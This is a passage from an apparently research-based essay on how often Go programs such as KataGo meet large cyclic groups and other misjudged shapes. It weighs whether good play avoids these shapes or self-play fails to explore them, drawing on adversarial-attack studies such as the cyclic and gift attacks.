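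A few famous players account for many of the games. Cho Chikun alone appears in 2,079 of PAGE's games, about 2% of the total. This can affect how often rare events appear in the records, because some players seek out complicated fights. Fairbairn lists three multiple-ko games by Lee Sedol, a number he calls "obviously above average".

Playing styles and komi have also changed. Gao and colleagues found that professionals' first 50 moves agreed with KataGo's preferences much more often after 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee. Agreement later in the game rose much more slowly. *PGD*, an earlier version of the same dataset, has 21,980 games with a komi of 5.5 and 26,819 with 7.5 (Gao 2022). A higher komi gives Black more reason to take risks, though I know of no evidence on whether that leads to more rings. It would be safest to report the rate separately for each decade, but the early decades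 have few games. Kwon's set has 781 professional games from the 1940s, against 21,768 from the 2000s.

### What statistical comparisons can tell us

A few researchers have compared human and program games statistically. Kwon measured the straight-line distance between each stone and the next one played, usually by the opponent. Most moves land near the previous one. Long jumps were a little more common in professional games than in games on Tygem and TOM, and much more common in 55 games that AlphaGo played against itself.

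Because 55 games is a small sample, Kwon checked whether the difference could be due to chance. Kwon drew 55 games at random, 10,000 times, from each of three human sets (Tygem games from 2016, TOM games from 2011 and professional games from 2016). Samples of professional games were very unlikely to look like AlphaGo's. Kwon takes the long jumps as a sign of skill at seeing the whole board.

We can't learn about rings from the distances, though. A player could build the same ring in one continuous fight, with every move next to the previous one, or from stones played at widely separated moments, and the distances would be very different.

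Coquidé, Georgeot and Giraud (2017), in *Distinguishing humans from computers in the game of go*, studied the shape patterns in the 3×3 square around each point where a player was about to move. There are 1,107 possible patterns if rotations, reflections and swapped colours count as the same. They linked two patterns whenever one move followed another within a distance of four points, and ranked the patterns with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. A pattern ranks highly if many links lead to it, especially from other highly ranked patterns.

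They built separate networks from 8,000 amateur games, 8,000 by GNU Go and 8,000 by Fuego, two older programs. To compare two rankings, they took the top 553 patterns and calculated

σ = √( Σ (aₖ − bₖ)² / 553 )

where aₖ and bₖ are the patterns in k-th place in each ranking, identified by number. Identical rankings give 0, and random ones give about 450. Two sets of 4,000 human games differed by 43.66, and two sets of 4,000 GNU Go games by 24.04. Human games differed from GNU Go games by 192.58, far more than either differed from itself. A set of 50 AlphaGo games also stood apart from the human games.

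Such small patterns can't reveal a large ring, because a 3×3 square on the side of one looks just like a square on any other wall of stones. Removing one stone can open a ring, yet this changes only the nine 3×3 squares that contain that point. Georgeot and Giraud (2011) introduced the method in *The game of go as a complex network* and state there that they keep only local features. *Move ordering and communities in complex networks describing the game of go*, a later paper on the method, classifies the connections between stones as a global feature.

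The samples are also too small. If rings appeared once in 10,000 games, 8,000 amateur games would contain about one. Even if they appeared once in 1,000 games, the chance of finding any in 55 AlphaGo games would be only about 5%.

The comparisons show that programs play measurably differently from people, and professionals from amateurs. If the frequency of small patterns differs this much, the frequency of rings might too, but neither study indicates in which direction.

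### Amateur games and copies of the attack

I would guess that amateur games contain more dangerous rings than professional ones. Amateurs misjudge which groups are alive, leave weak groups unattended and often play on when far behind, which gives rings more chances to form and be captured. Asia Economy notes that amateur games commonly end with a gap of tens of points, sometimes over 100, which suggests that large groups die in them fairly often.

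On the other hand, Lin expects that most players will never see a two-headed dragon, which suggests that this kind of ring, at least, is rare among amateurs too. Someone who plays 5,000 games in a lifetime would see about five if the shape appeared in one game in 1,000, and would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one if it appeared in one game in 10,000. But players might well fail to recognise the shape, so Lin's expectation is weak evidence.

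Kwon's set of more than 1.5 million Tygem games could settle how often these shapes appear in human play. It ends in 2016, years before anyone used cyclic groups to beat Go programs. A count should separate professional from amateur games, because a rate from one could be badly wrong for the other.

Newer server records are harder to use because people began copying the attack once it became public. In the discussion where Wu gave the estimate, a member of the team that found the attack mentioned a poster on the Chinese video site Bilibili who seems to have repeated Pelrine's nine-stone win against KataGo.

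A few such players can produce more large rings than arise naturally. If even one in ten of the adversary's 2,300 games on KGS contained a large ring, that would be 230 rings, as many as 2.3 million ordinary games would produce at one ring per 10,000 games.

Most of the distortion should be in games against programs, because a human opponent is likely to see the capture coming and save the ring. Leaving out games by known program accounts would help, but some people secretly use programs to choose their moves, and an opponent who suspects this has a good reason to try the attack. The simplest way to measure the natural frequency would be to use only games from before late 2022.

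## Other shapes that programs misjudge, and how common each one is

Strong Go programs also misjudge several other shapes. These include ladders, which are among the most common tactics in the game, so rarity is a less natural explanation for the trouble with cyclic groups than it would be if programs went wrong only on rare shapes. Wang and colleagues list most of the known failures, drawing largely on discussions with Wu. The frequencies are mostly rough judgments, because there seem to be no published counts.

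### Ladders

In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board. On each turn, the defender has only one move that avoids immediate capture and the attacker has only one that continues the chase, so the same shape repeats one step further on. The defender loses the whole group if the chase reaches the edge or the attacker's own stones, but escapes if it reaches one of the defender's other stones, which usually leaves the attacker's position badly weakened.

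Beginners often learn ladders before any other tactic. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, the forum user xela writes that a ladder crossing the whole board can require reading about 60 moves ahead, but there are almost no choices along the way.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* uses 1,655,000 ladder positions from a million games between strong amateurs on Tygem. These figures don't show how often ladders occur, because the sample was chosen to have equal numbers of successful and failed escapes, and some games must have supplied more than one position. Still, so many positions could hardly have been found if ladders were rare.

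Despite all this practice, programs without special help are bad at predicting whether a ladder will work. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* notes that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders. Wang and colleagues report the problem in many programs, especially early in the game, and sometimes even when the search examines thousands of positions per move.

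The Tygem researchers tested two networks that had learned from the same human games. One was a convolutional network, the usual kind in Go programs, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. The other also had transformer layers. The researchers froze each network and trained a small extra output to predict from its internal activity whether the defender would escape. The predictions were right for 59% of ladders with the convolutional network and 80% with the other. Uncertain answers counted as wrong, so 59% is somewhat better than a comparison with 50% suggests. Since both networks had seen the same ladders, the difference must come from their design and not from how common ladders are.

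*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) reports a similar difficulty. Of the four board patterns it tested for in the internal activity of Go networks, ladders were by far the hardest to detect.

Wu thinks the hard part is learning that a stone far away across empty space can matter. The search can solve a ladder by playing it out, but it doesn't carry the answer over to other lines of play, so it may have to solve the same ladder dozens or hundreds of times. A person reads the ladder once and remembers the result.

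Wu added a hand-written routine to KataGo that reads ladders and marks in the network's input which stones they would capture. As far as Wu could tell, KataGo then stopped misplaying ordinary ladders.

The fix made KataGo worse in the rare positions where a player should chase stones in a ladder that doesn't work. In these positions, the chase helps to capture something else on the far side of the board. Lee Sedol once won a famous game this way. KataGo now spends less of its search on the chase because the ladder is already marked as a failure. Wu accepted this because ordinary ladders are at least 100 times as common as these exceptions.

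### Very large groups with few liberties

Networks count the liberties of small groups well but have trouble with large, sprawling ones. According to Wang and colleagues, programs occasionally fail to detect that a very large group can be captured on the next move. The known examples are slightly unusual positions that an intermediate player would easily judge correctly.

People testing Leela Zero found several positions of this kind. The forum thread *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?* describes a similar mistake in a handicap game. Leela Zero estimated its chance of winning as high as 90%, but missed the danger of filling one of its own liberties, even when it searched 10,000 positions.

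There is no figure for how often a large group is about to be captured. Large groups are common, but most have plenty of liberties or two eyes, so this situation must be much rarer.

KataGo receives liberty counts as part of its input, while Leela Zero does not, because its developers wanted to use as little human knowledge as possible. In *Some Questions about Lizzie/LZ*, Wu, posting as lightvector, reported that with these counts, blind spots about liberty shortages "go away entirely, at least as far as I can tell". The cyclic attack later showed that this was too optimistic, since KataGo still rates a dying ring as safe. A liberty count measures how close a group is to capture now, not who will win a long capturing race.

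Jane Street describes large-scale fights as a known weakness of these programs even in ordinary games, but practice on a particular fight can help. After the week of special training on *Igo Hatsuyoron* problem 120, KataGo responded correctly to differences of a single liberty in the problem's main fights. However, this was only one problem, and it took up most of the training games.

### The Flying Dagger opening

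A joseki is a standard sequence of corner moves that usually gives both players a fair result. The Flying Dagger, named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting, is one of the most complicated. In some variations a player has to find very unusual moves to avoid falling behind, and programs often miss them.

KataGo's developers addressed this by adding a large collection of variations to the training. KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* explains that they used human games and other outside material for 5% to 10% of the training. Some self-play games started from positions in this material. Others included a "hint", a surprising and possibly good move that the search had to examine more deeply. KataGo still played out the games itself.

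Wu (writing as lightvector, 2021) explains in *KataGo 1.9.0 released!* that KataGo learns a suggested move only if it turns out well in these games. Wu also asked players to report other blind spots in joseki. KataGo still uses the method, but it works only for problems that somebody has already noticed.

The outside data may have slowed KataGo's general progress. KataGo's training history gives ratings for a 157-day run that used no outside data for the first 117 days. The rating of its 40-block network rose 74 points between days 96 and 117, but only 3 points over roughly the next four weeks, while the developers were trying out the outside data. Progress may have been slowing anyway. The ratings also come from games among KataGo's own networks, so learning positions that those networks seldom reach would do little to raise them.

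A later match suggests that self-play alone doesn't easily fix the problem, though two games are weak evidence. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a transformer network entirely on its own games, without KataGo's hand-made positions. *Vision transformer* reports that the professional Ryan Li played the Flying Dagger against it, an opening KataGo had needed help with, and had a considerable advantage by move 61. Li won, although the program examined 65,536 positions per move. Li agreed to avoid the opening in a rematch, and the program won by four points.

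The opening doesn't seem to be rare. In the rematch the program gave Li the chance to start it again, and KataGo rated Li's simpler alternative as very slightly worse. But if the players had three reasonable choices at each of ten moves, the opening would have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 long variations, most of which would seldom appear in training even if the opening appeared regularly.

### Mirror Go

In mirror Go, one player copies the other by always playing on the point directly opposite across the centre of the board. Black can take the centre point first and then start copying, but this usually isn't enough to make up for komi. Mirror Go is harder to refute when White copies, because White gets komi and so wins if the position stays symmetrical. Black has to break the symmetry eventually, and the centre point is useful for this because it has no mirror image.

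A player in the forum thread *Mirror Go as white* tried copying KataGo's moves. The game stayed even for a long time while KataGo built a capturing race worth about 100 points. KataGo then played the centre point, which connected several of its stones and won the race. Wu replied that this skill is partly hand-coded. KataGo has logic that pushes it gently towards such plans, and more strongly in harder cases. This logic is normally off during analysis because it would distort the estimated chances of winning.

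Mirror Go is probably almost absent from self-play. Spight writes in *What about mirror go?* that "the bots don't mirror". Spight suggested training a program against a version of itself that copies its moves for the first 30, 50 or 100 moves. Mirror games would be much easier to count than rings, since a computer would only have to check whether each move is the previous one rotated by 180 degrees.

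Wang and colleagues don't consider mirror Go a consistent weakness, even for programs without special logic to handle it. Games are long enough that an ordinary good move usually happens to break the symmetry, so copying wins only occasionally. Rarity alone doesn't guarantee a serious failure, since programs can evidently cope fairly well with some situations they have hardly ever practised.

### The gift attack

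Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack when they trained a new adversary against KataGo's strongest network of December 2023. The adversary won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits per move, well above the 64 that the team considers enough for superhuman play. Training the adversary took about 6% as much computing as training the KataGo network.

The attack gets the victim to give away two stones for nothing. Picture three points in a row, A, B and C, with the adversary's stones around A and B and the victim's around C. The victim has a stone on B, and the other two points are empty. The exchange then goes like this:

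1. The victim plays A, which leaves its two stones with a single liberty at C.
2. The adversary plays C and captures both stones.
3. The victim wants to play B again and capture the stone on C, but superko forbids it.

The recapture would leave one victim stone on B, with A and C empty, exactly as before the gift. The ordinary ko rule would allow this because the adversary took two stones rather than one, but superko does not. The victim must therefore play elsewhere first, and the adversary uses the extra move to secure an eye. If that is the second eye of a group the victim had counted as dead, the whole group lives.

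Even if the recapture were legal, the gift would gain the victim nothing, because recapturing would only restore the earlier position with the adversary to move.

*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes a typical game. By move 24, the victim gave itself a 98% chance of winning. It first offered the adversary two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless, and did so repeatedly afterwards. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, and from then on capturing two stones there would revive its dead group. The victim offered them at move 344. The adversary captured them on the next move and had its second eye by move 347. The same thing happened on the left side at move 366, and the adversary won by 10.5 points.

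KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its input marks any move that superko currently forbids. But the mark on B can appear only after the adversary captures the two stones. To avoid giving the stones away, the network or the search has to account for the ban two moves earlier.

Wu found that the network's direct outputs in these positions did not change when the superko rule did. Ignoring the rule is nearly always correct, since by Wu's estimate the choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. KataGo's *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries*, which accompanies its opening books for small boards, also describes such differences as very rare in practice.

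The shape itself is much more common. Wu says that it and similar shapes arise reasonably often in real games, usually after a different order of moves that makes them harmless. If the victim had played A first and B later, the recapture would leave a stone on B, whereas the earlier position had one on A. The position would be new, so the recapture would be legal. It would also be legal if the players had added stones elsewhere since the gift. Wu's best guess is that the network learned from the many harmless cases that the shape is safe, and applied this to the rare order of moves in which superko decides the result.

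Counting the shape alone is therefore not enough, because KataGo's training games might contain plenty of examples but hardly any in which the recapture was both important and illegal.

The mistake lies only two or three moves ahead, so more search corrects it fairly easily. Pelrine learned the attack and beat KataGo at one visit per move, after preparing three places where it might give away stones. Several human attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never gave away the stones, even though the shapes were ready.

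Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudge positions from the gift attack, so the weakness predates 2023. In February 2024 Wu added such positions to KataGo's training. The same adversary then lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits, which puts its win rate below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. This was a clearer improvement than retraining on cyclic positions had produced. It doesn't rule out a new version of the gift attack, because the adversary had not trained against the improved network.

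### A board made by hand

Wang and colleagues also built a position by hand that a person can win easily but KataGo often loses. Black has several separate columns of stones and a simple way to connect them all. If White plays between two columns, Black connects those two, and otherwise Black connects any pair that is still separate. The connected columns surround a large white group, which Black then captures to win.

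When KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the time. The team attributes this to Black having to follow the plan over many moves without a lapse. If Black fails to answer even once, White can permanently cut two columns apart. The chance of a lapse on any one move could be quite small. If Black needed 20 correct answers and had a 2.5% chance of missing each one, it would answer all of them correctly only 0.975²⁰ ≈ 60% of the time.

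The position looks nothing like a real game, so it would practically never arise naturally. An opponent also has no obvious way to steer KataGo into it. Large cyclic groups are a more serious weakness because the adversary can reliably produce them from an empty board.

### Frequency and failure compared

Where a rare case closely resembles a common one, the table gives them separate rows. The figure for cyclic groups is Wu's estimate.

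| Shape | How often it arises | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ladder | Very common | Programs without a ladder input misjudge who wins the chase |
| Failed ladder that is worth chasing | At most 1% as common as ordinary ladders | KataGo searches the chase too little |
| Very large group with few liberties | Uncommon, no figure | Programs overlook an imminent capture |
| Flying Dagger opening | Fairly common, but each long variation is rare | Programs miss unusual but necessary moves |
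| Mirror Go | Almost never in self-play | Programs lose occasionally |
| Gift shape, recapture legal | Fairly common | Nothing serious |
| Gift shape, recapture forbidden | Very rare | KataGo gives away two stones and revives a dead group |
| Hand-made board | Practically never | KataGo loses 40% of games from the winning side |
| Large cyclic group in danger | Probably under 1 game in 1,000 | KataGo rates the group as safe |

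## The view that strong play avoids these shapes

Large cyclic groups may be rare because making them is bad play. If good players on both sides avoid them, they will hardly ever appear in professional games or in a strong program's self-play, and only an opponent who plays badly will create them. KataGo's errors about cyclic groups would then involve positions that strong players never need.

Hardly anyone argues in print that strong play avoids these shapes. Wang et al. and Gleave et al. both report that the shapes are rare, but neither explains why. The clearest statement of the view comes from a user in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, who writes that "no human player of a decent level" would let an opponent build such a position. Elsewhere the view is mostly an unstated assumption.

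### The case for avoidance

A large ring usually ends up in danger only when both players make unusual decisions. One player has to leave some stones enclosed without making them live or connecting them to friendly stones. The other has to build a long wall around those stones without securing two eyes, and then let the opponent surround the wall from outside. Good players usually settle such fights much earlier. The enclosed side makes eyes or breaks out while it still can, or gives up the stones for good. The surrounding side captures the stones inside or makes eyes as soon as its own safety is in doubt.

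The adversary's play fits this view. KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90% before move 10, so the adversary gives away most of its chances before it starts on the ring. It ended up ranked around 17 kyu on KGS. That rank may slightly understate its skill, because its search predicted human opponents' moves as if they were KataGo's. But Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since the adversary also transfers poorly between versions of KataGo. Letting it search more than 600 positions per move doesn't help either.

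An experienced Go player who commented on Gleave and colleagues' article noticed that the adversary plays badly even when its plan works. It often reaches a theoretically won position, blunders it away several times and then wins it back, apparently because it has learned that KataGo seldom punishes these mistakes. Human attackers who are winning usually leave the opponent no chance to recover. The adversary's plan is poor against an opponent who understands rings.

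Another argument for this view is the similarity between human and program play. People learn Go from teachers, books and each other, while KataGo learned by playing itself. If both seldom produce large rings in danger, good play is a natural explanation. However, the similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wu based the estimate for self-play largely on professional games.

### Whether building a ring is a mistake

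"Strong play avoids these shapes" could mean that correct play in Go rarely leads to a large ring. It could also mean that KataGo avoids rings because its evaluations account for the danger. The first claim could be true even if KataGo's evaluations didn't account for the danger at all.

The claim that strong play avoids these shapes is plausible for games between two good players, but nobody can check it because nobody knows what perfect play on a full board looks like. Strong programs are an imperfect guide to perfect play. In *Analysing KataGo* (2024), KataGo succeeded in 90.8% of its matches against an exact solver, a program that works out the perfect move instead of estimating it. A perfect player might therefore build rings even if KataGo never did in self-play.

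The five groups from professional games on Brouwer's list survived because they formed rings, so a ring is not in itself a mistake.

Closing the ring can even be the best move. In Pelrine's win over KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine had the inside group in place by move 36. By move 95, according to Wang and colleagues, KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in its own ring. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210, when it could no longer save the stones. KataGo's fatal error was failing to defend the ring after completing it.

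A ring can also form from moves that each look good. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes a game against a version of KataGo that had trained repeatedly against cyclic attacks. The adversary led it into making bamboo joints, which are often an efficient way to link stones. The joints appeared at moves 24, 28 and 52, and by move 102 the stones were part of a large ring.

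Good technique also contributes to the problem, since the attack depends on KataGo leaving dead stones on the board, as strong players do. Tseng and colleagues point out that a person could defeat the main cyclic attacks they studied by capturing the inside group before the opponent captures the ring. This is easy because the inside groups have few liberties and no defence. Correct play against such an opponent could therefore include building the ring, leaving the dead stones inside and capturing them just in time.

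One participant in *Go has been un-solved*, the discussion in which Wu gave the 0.1% estimate, argues that a policy of never building rings would lose at Go. Some rings are worth building, and a player who refused to connect stones whenever doing so completed a ring would often have to let the opponent cut them apart.

### Whether KataGo recognises the danger

If KataGo avoided rings because it evaluated them as dangerous, it should also avoid them when an opponent tries to induce one. Such avoidance would most likely appear in the games KataGo won against the cyclic adversary. Wang and colleagues examined ten of these games, played with 1,600 visits. In all ten, KataGo had built a complete ring or one missing a single stone.

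In four of the ten, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn with correct play, but it let KataGo save the stones. In some of these cases, the adversary delayed the capture because its search modelled KataGo as playing without search, and so predicted no defence. The adversary may also misjudge rings itself, or be too weak at Go to complete the capture.

In the other six games, the adversary never had a clear chance to capture. KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting the ring to another of its groups. It may have detected the danger in some of these games, but Wang and colleagues note that its moves typically also fit the ordinary play of a player who is far ahead and wants to finish the game.

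If the ten games were typical, KataGo probably avoids the ring in fewer than 26% of its wins. At a rate of 26%, the chance of finding no avoidance in ten wins would be 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%.

More search doesn't seem to make much difference. In 50 games against KataGo at 1 million visits, the adversary won 41 and lost nine. In five of the losses, it had trapped a ring and reached a winning position before making a mistake that let KataGo escape. If the 41 wins also came from rings, as most of this adversary's wins did, then KataGo built a ring in at least 46 of the 50 games, or 92%.

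KataGo escaped in those five games largely because the adversary predicted its moves badly. The researchers went back to the adversary's last winning position in each game and had it simulate KataGo's search as well as its network. The adversary found a correct move in two of the five positions with 10 simulated visits, in three with 100, and in all five with 100,000.

Wang and colleagues offer one hint that strong play avoids these shapes. They suggest that KataGo may win more often with extra search partly because it becomes less likely to build rings, without judging them any better. They compare this to a person who hates mushrooms, who is less likely to eat a poisonous one but no better at identifying it. They mention this only as something that could complicate the interpretation of the win rates, and they do not report how often rings formed at each level of search.

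To get around the complication, they tested KataGo on fixed positions from ten games that it had lost at 1,600 visits. Each was the last position from which it could still have won, so the trap was already there and KataGo could no longer avoid it. They then varied the amount of search:

| Visits | Positions where KataGo preferred a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
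| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

So extra search improves KataGo's judgment once it is in trouble. It might also reduce the number of rings, which someone could check by counting them in games played at different levels of search. The 50 games at 1 million visits suggest that any effect is small, at least against an opponent who is trying to produce a ring.

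Even a clear drop in the number of rings wouldn't prove that KataGo detects the danger. A program that is far ahead usually has many winning moves, and some of them happen to disrupt the ring. Wu suggests in *Go has been un-solved* that different programs may "accidentally" prefer moves that make the attack harder or easier, even though every program Wu tested misjudges rings. The player who commented on Gleave and colleagues' article adds that a program can find the refutation of the attack by chance, without detecting that it was in trouble.

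The direction of KataGo's error also counts against deliberate avoidance. According to a reply that appears to be Wu's in the thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, KataGo rates a cyclic group as more alive than it is, no matter which side owns it. That error gives KataGo no reason to avoid building such a group, and may even lead it to favor doing so.

The effect on self-play is harder to predict because both sides overrate the ring. Its owner has a reason to close it and the opponent has a reason to prevent that, so the error could make rings either more or less common. If it makes them less common, some of their rarity is due to KataGo's misjudgment and not to good play. Nobody appears to have tested this.

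### The early network that defended by habit

One weak version of KataGo did resist a related attack fairly well. Wang and colleagues sampled the adversary's games at about ten stages of its training to see how its strategy developed. At each stage, they took five games against each of four victims. One victim was cp39, a network from early in KataGo's training, playing without search.

About 40% of the way through its training, the adversary was consistently beating two later KataGo networks that also played without search. It got them to build a large group with few liberties and left many single stones around it, each of which KataGo could capture on its next move. KataGo didn't account for its dwindling liberties, and it often lost everything by filling one of its own last two to secure a connection.

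Against cp39, the same approach worked less and less often. The researchers think cp39 played more defensive moves when far ahead but judged the positions no better than the later networks did. It captured many of the loose stones even when moves elsewhere would have gained more points, and these captures happened to save the large group. The adversary still won a fair number of games, which suggests that cp39 wasn't reliably detecting the trap.

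The large group was usually not a ring at this stage of the adversary's training, so the episode is only indirect evidence about cyclic groups. However, the later attacks that worked against KataGo's strongest network also transferred poorly to cp39, perhaps partly because of cp39's defensive habit.

Tseng and colleagues describe a similar habit in some human beginners, who rush to capture stones that are already dead. This wastes moves but can stop an opponent from using those stones later. Tseng and colleagues call this protection unstable because beginners lose it when they learn that the captures are unnecessary.

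If KataGo went through the same change, becoming stronger made it more vulnerable. It would have learned to stop making moves that gain nothing against a normal opponent, including some that had protected it from traps. If strong programs avoided rings because they understood them better, one would expect becoming stronger to make them less vulnerable.

### Why avoidance would not excuse the error

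Even if two perfect players would never build a large ring, a program would still need to handle rings correctly, because its opponent may not play perfectly. In a two-player zero-sum game like Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss, there is always a strategy that guarantees at least a certain result against every possible opponent, including one who plays badly on purpose.

The guarantee comes from the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player can do better by changing only their own. Let u(s, t) be the program's chance of winning when it uses strategy s and its opponent uses strategy t. If s\* and t\* form an equilibrium, then for *every* strategy t that the opponent might choose,

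u(s\*, t) ≥ u(s\*, t\*) = v

where v is the value of the game to the program. The reason is simple. If some t pushed the program's chance below v, it would raise the opponent's chance by the same amount. The opponent would then prefer t to t\*, and the pair would not have been an equilibrium.

Here is a small game with invented numbers. The opponent chooses between a normal opening and an unusual one that makes a ring more likely, and the program replies. The percentages are the program's chances of winning.

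```
Opponent
├── normal opening → Program
│       ├── good reply ................... 50%
│       └── poor reply ................... 20%
└── odd opening → Program
        ├── captures the inside group ... 100%
        └── ignores the inside group ...... 0%
```

The program's best reply wins 50% of the time after the normal opening and always wins after the odd one. A sensible opponent therefore chooses the normal opening, and the value of the game is 50%. Two perfect players never reach the odd opening, which parallels the view that strong play avoids rings.

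A program might reply well to the normal opening but ignore the inside group after the odd one. It would score 50% against opponents who choose the normal opening, and so look perfect. But an opponent who finds the flaw can choose the odd opening and win every time. The program's guaranteed result is therefore 0%, so its strategy isn't part of any equilibrium, even though its only mistake is in a branch that perfect players never enter.

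The program doesn't have to find the *best* reply to the odd opening. Suppose it had a third option, a clumsy defence that wins 70% of the time. That defence would waste much of the advantage the opponent had given away, but the opponent would still do better with the normal opening. Similarly, the adversary's poor start could give KataGo enough of a lead to defend its ring wastefully.

Researchers measure this kind of flaw by a strategy's exploitability, the gap between the value of the game and the strategy's result against the opponent that does best against it. Any adversary that beats the program gives a lower bound on its exploitability, since a better adversary might exist. With a half point in the komi, Go has no ties, so one colour has a winning strategy, and a perfect player who takes each colour equally often would win at least half of all games. KataGo at 4,096 visits won 2.7%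 of its games against the cyclic adversary. If the colours were evenly split, its exploitability was at least 50 − 2.7 = 47.3 percentage points, out of a possible 50.

KataGo's weakness against the adversary doesn't show in its results against normal opponents. KataGo beats human professionals, who beat novices, who beat the adversary, which beats KataGo. A rating can't represent this circle because it places every player on a single scale. Wang and colleagues note that earlier research had led people to expect fewer such circles as players get stronger.

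A perfect Go player would both play well and be safe from unusual opponents, so the rules of Go don't force a program to choose between the two. Tseng and colleagues make this point in explaining why they expected Go to be a favourable test of robustness. Real networks have limited capacity and training, so it may be sensible to train them mostly on positions that good players reach. That could explain why KataGo misjudges rings, but it still loses games because of these errors.

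Punishing bad moves can also require knowledge that players don't get from good openings. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gives an example from the 5×5 board, which computers have completely solved. Black normally starts in the centre and takes the whole board. If Black deliberately starts with a worse move, some of the best continuations are not at all obvious. On a full board, a program has to learn such replies from practice, and it gets that practice in self-play only if one side keeps making the bad moves.

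## The view that self-play never explores these shapes

In ordinary self-play, neither side has a reason to keep making bad moves. According to the second explanation, KataGo's training games therefore hardly ever reach a position where one side attacks a large ring, so training doesn't correct KataGo's mistake about rings.

Tseng and colleagues offer a version of this view as a hypothesis. After finding the weakness in a program with a different kind of network, they named self-play as "a likely remaining candidate" for the cause. They reason that a program whose only opponent is equally strong and judges positions the same way may explore too little, and could then settle on a method of assessing groups that fails on rings. They also leave open the possibility that the fault lies in deep learning more generally.

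### How both sides share the mistake

Suppose Black has a large ring that White could capture with correct play, but the network gives Black a 99% chance of winning. In self-play, the same network guides both colours:

1. White's search tries the first move of the attack. The resulting positions still look lost for White, because the network still rates the ring as safe.
2. White plays elsewhere, for a small gain.
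3. Black's search finds no threat to the ring, so Black doesn't defend it.
4. The ring survives to the end of the game, and Black wins.
5. The program records a win for Black in every position of the game, including those where White could have captured the ring.

The last step is a normal part of AlphaZero's method. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) explains that after a game ends, the program attaches the result to every position in that game.

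The 99% estimate is accurate in a sense. The value output is trained to predict the results of games between two copies of the current program, which can differ greatly from the results of perfect play. If White carries out the attack in one such game in 200 and loses the rest, the correct prediction is a 99.5% chance for Black, even though a competent opponent playing White might win every time.

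The opposite mistake should be easier to correct. If the network rated a safe ring as doomed, White would attack it and fail, and the results would raise the estimate of the ring's safety. Self-play therefore tests low estimates of a group's safety more thoroughly than high ones. This may be why KataGo overrates the safety of rings.

A shared mistake isn't enough to explain the weakness, though. KataGo started from random play, when it misjudged almost every kind of group, and it learned to handle ordinary groups very well. Ordinary groups are often captured by accident, so the network can first learn to recognise a group that is one move from capture. The search can then find captures slightly further ahead, and over many generations the network learns to judge earlier positions correctly. The same process could work for rings, but only if rings came close to being captured in enough training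 games.

Search doesn't make up for the missing experience. Wang and colleagues took 25 of the adversary's wins against KataGo at a modest level of search and counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture. The average was 6.4 moves, but in six games the gap was only three. KataGo still chose a losing move in all six of those positions with 1,600 visits, slightly more than the 1,500 used in its fullest self-play searches at the time. With 500,000 visits, it got five of the six right.

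### Why random moves rarely build a ring

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, explains that playing a very large number of games improves the coverage of possible positions, and that the exploration built into the search should then bring in enough new positions. It also warns that coverage can suffer if the positions in the training data are too closely related.

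AlphaZero-style programs get variety from two main sources. One is the noise that they add to the policy before a search. The other is the choice of move afterwards, because during training the program doesn't always play the move it examined most. It plays move a with probability

N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ)

where N(a) is the number of times the search went through that move and the sum covers all available moves. The temperature, τ, sets how random the choice is. Suppose the search went through three moves 900, 90 and 10 times. At a temperature of 1, the program plays them 90%, 9% and 1% of the time. At 0.5, the figures are about 99%, 1% and 0.01%.

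Neither source helps much with a long plan. The program draws new noise for each search, so if the noise favours the first move of a plan, it is no more likely than usual to favour the second. After a surprising move, the next search uses the same network to look for the best continuation. If the network assigns no value to attacking a ring, the program will usually drop the attack.

Suppose an attack needs 15 particular moves and the program plays each with a probability of 2%, independently of the others. The chance of all 15 is 0.02¹⁵, or about 3 in 10²⁶. At 30% each, it is 0.3¹⁵, or about 1 in 70 million. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 56.6 million self-play games, which gives these expected numbers:

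| Chance of each move | Chance of all 15 | Expected in 56.6 million games |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 in 10²⁶ | Practically none |
| 30% | 1 in 70 million | About 1 |
| 50% | 1 in 33,000 | About 1,700 |
| 63% | 1 in 1,000 | About 55,000 |

The result depends almost entirely on the assumed probability. A plan of moves that all look bad will never arise by chance, but 15 moves that each look fairly natural could arise thousands of times. The last row matches Wu's upper limit of 0.1% for dangerous rings.

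The example leaves out that a program can build many different rings and can often play the moves in a different order. Fifteen moves have about 1.3 × 10¹² possible orders. If any order worked, the chance of completing the ring at 2% per move would rise to about 4 in 10¹⁴, which is still far too low to matter.

The moves also aren't independent, which matters more. Closing a ring can be the best move on the board, and a half-built ring makes some of the remaining moves more likely. An ordinary reply from the opponent can also end the attack by connecting the ring to another group. The example also doesn't account for learning. One successful attack would supply at most a few dozen of the billions of training samples, and the network might learn nothing lasting from them.

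### How the adversary found the attack

Wang and colleagues' adversary did not start with the shared mistake, because its network began with random weights. It also trained only on its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo without learning to imitate it.

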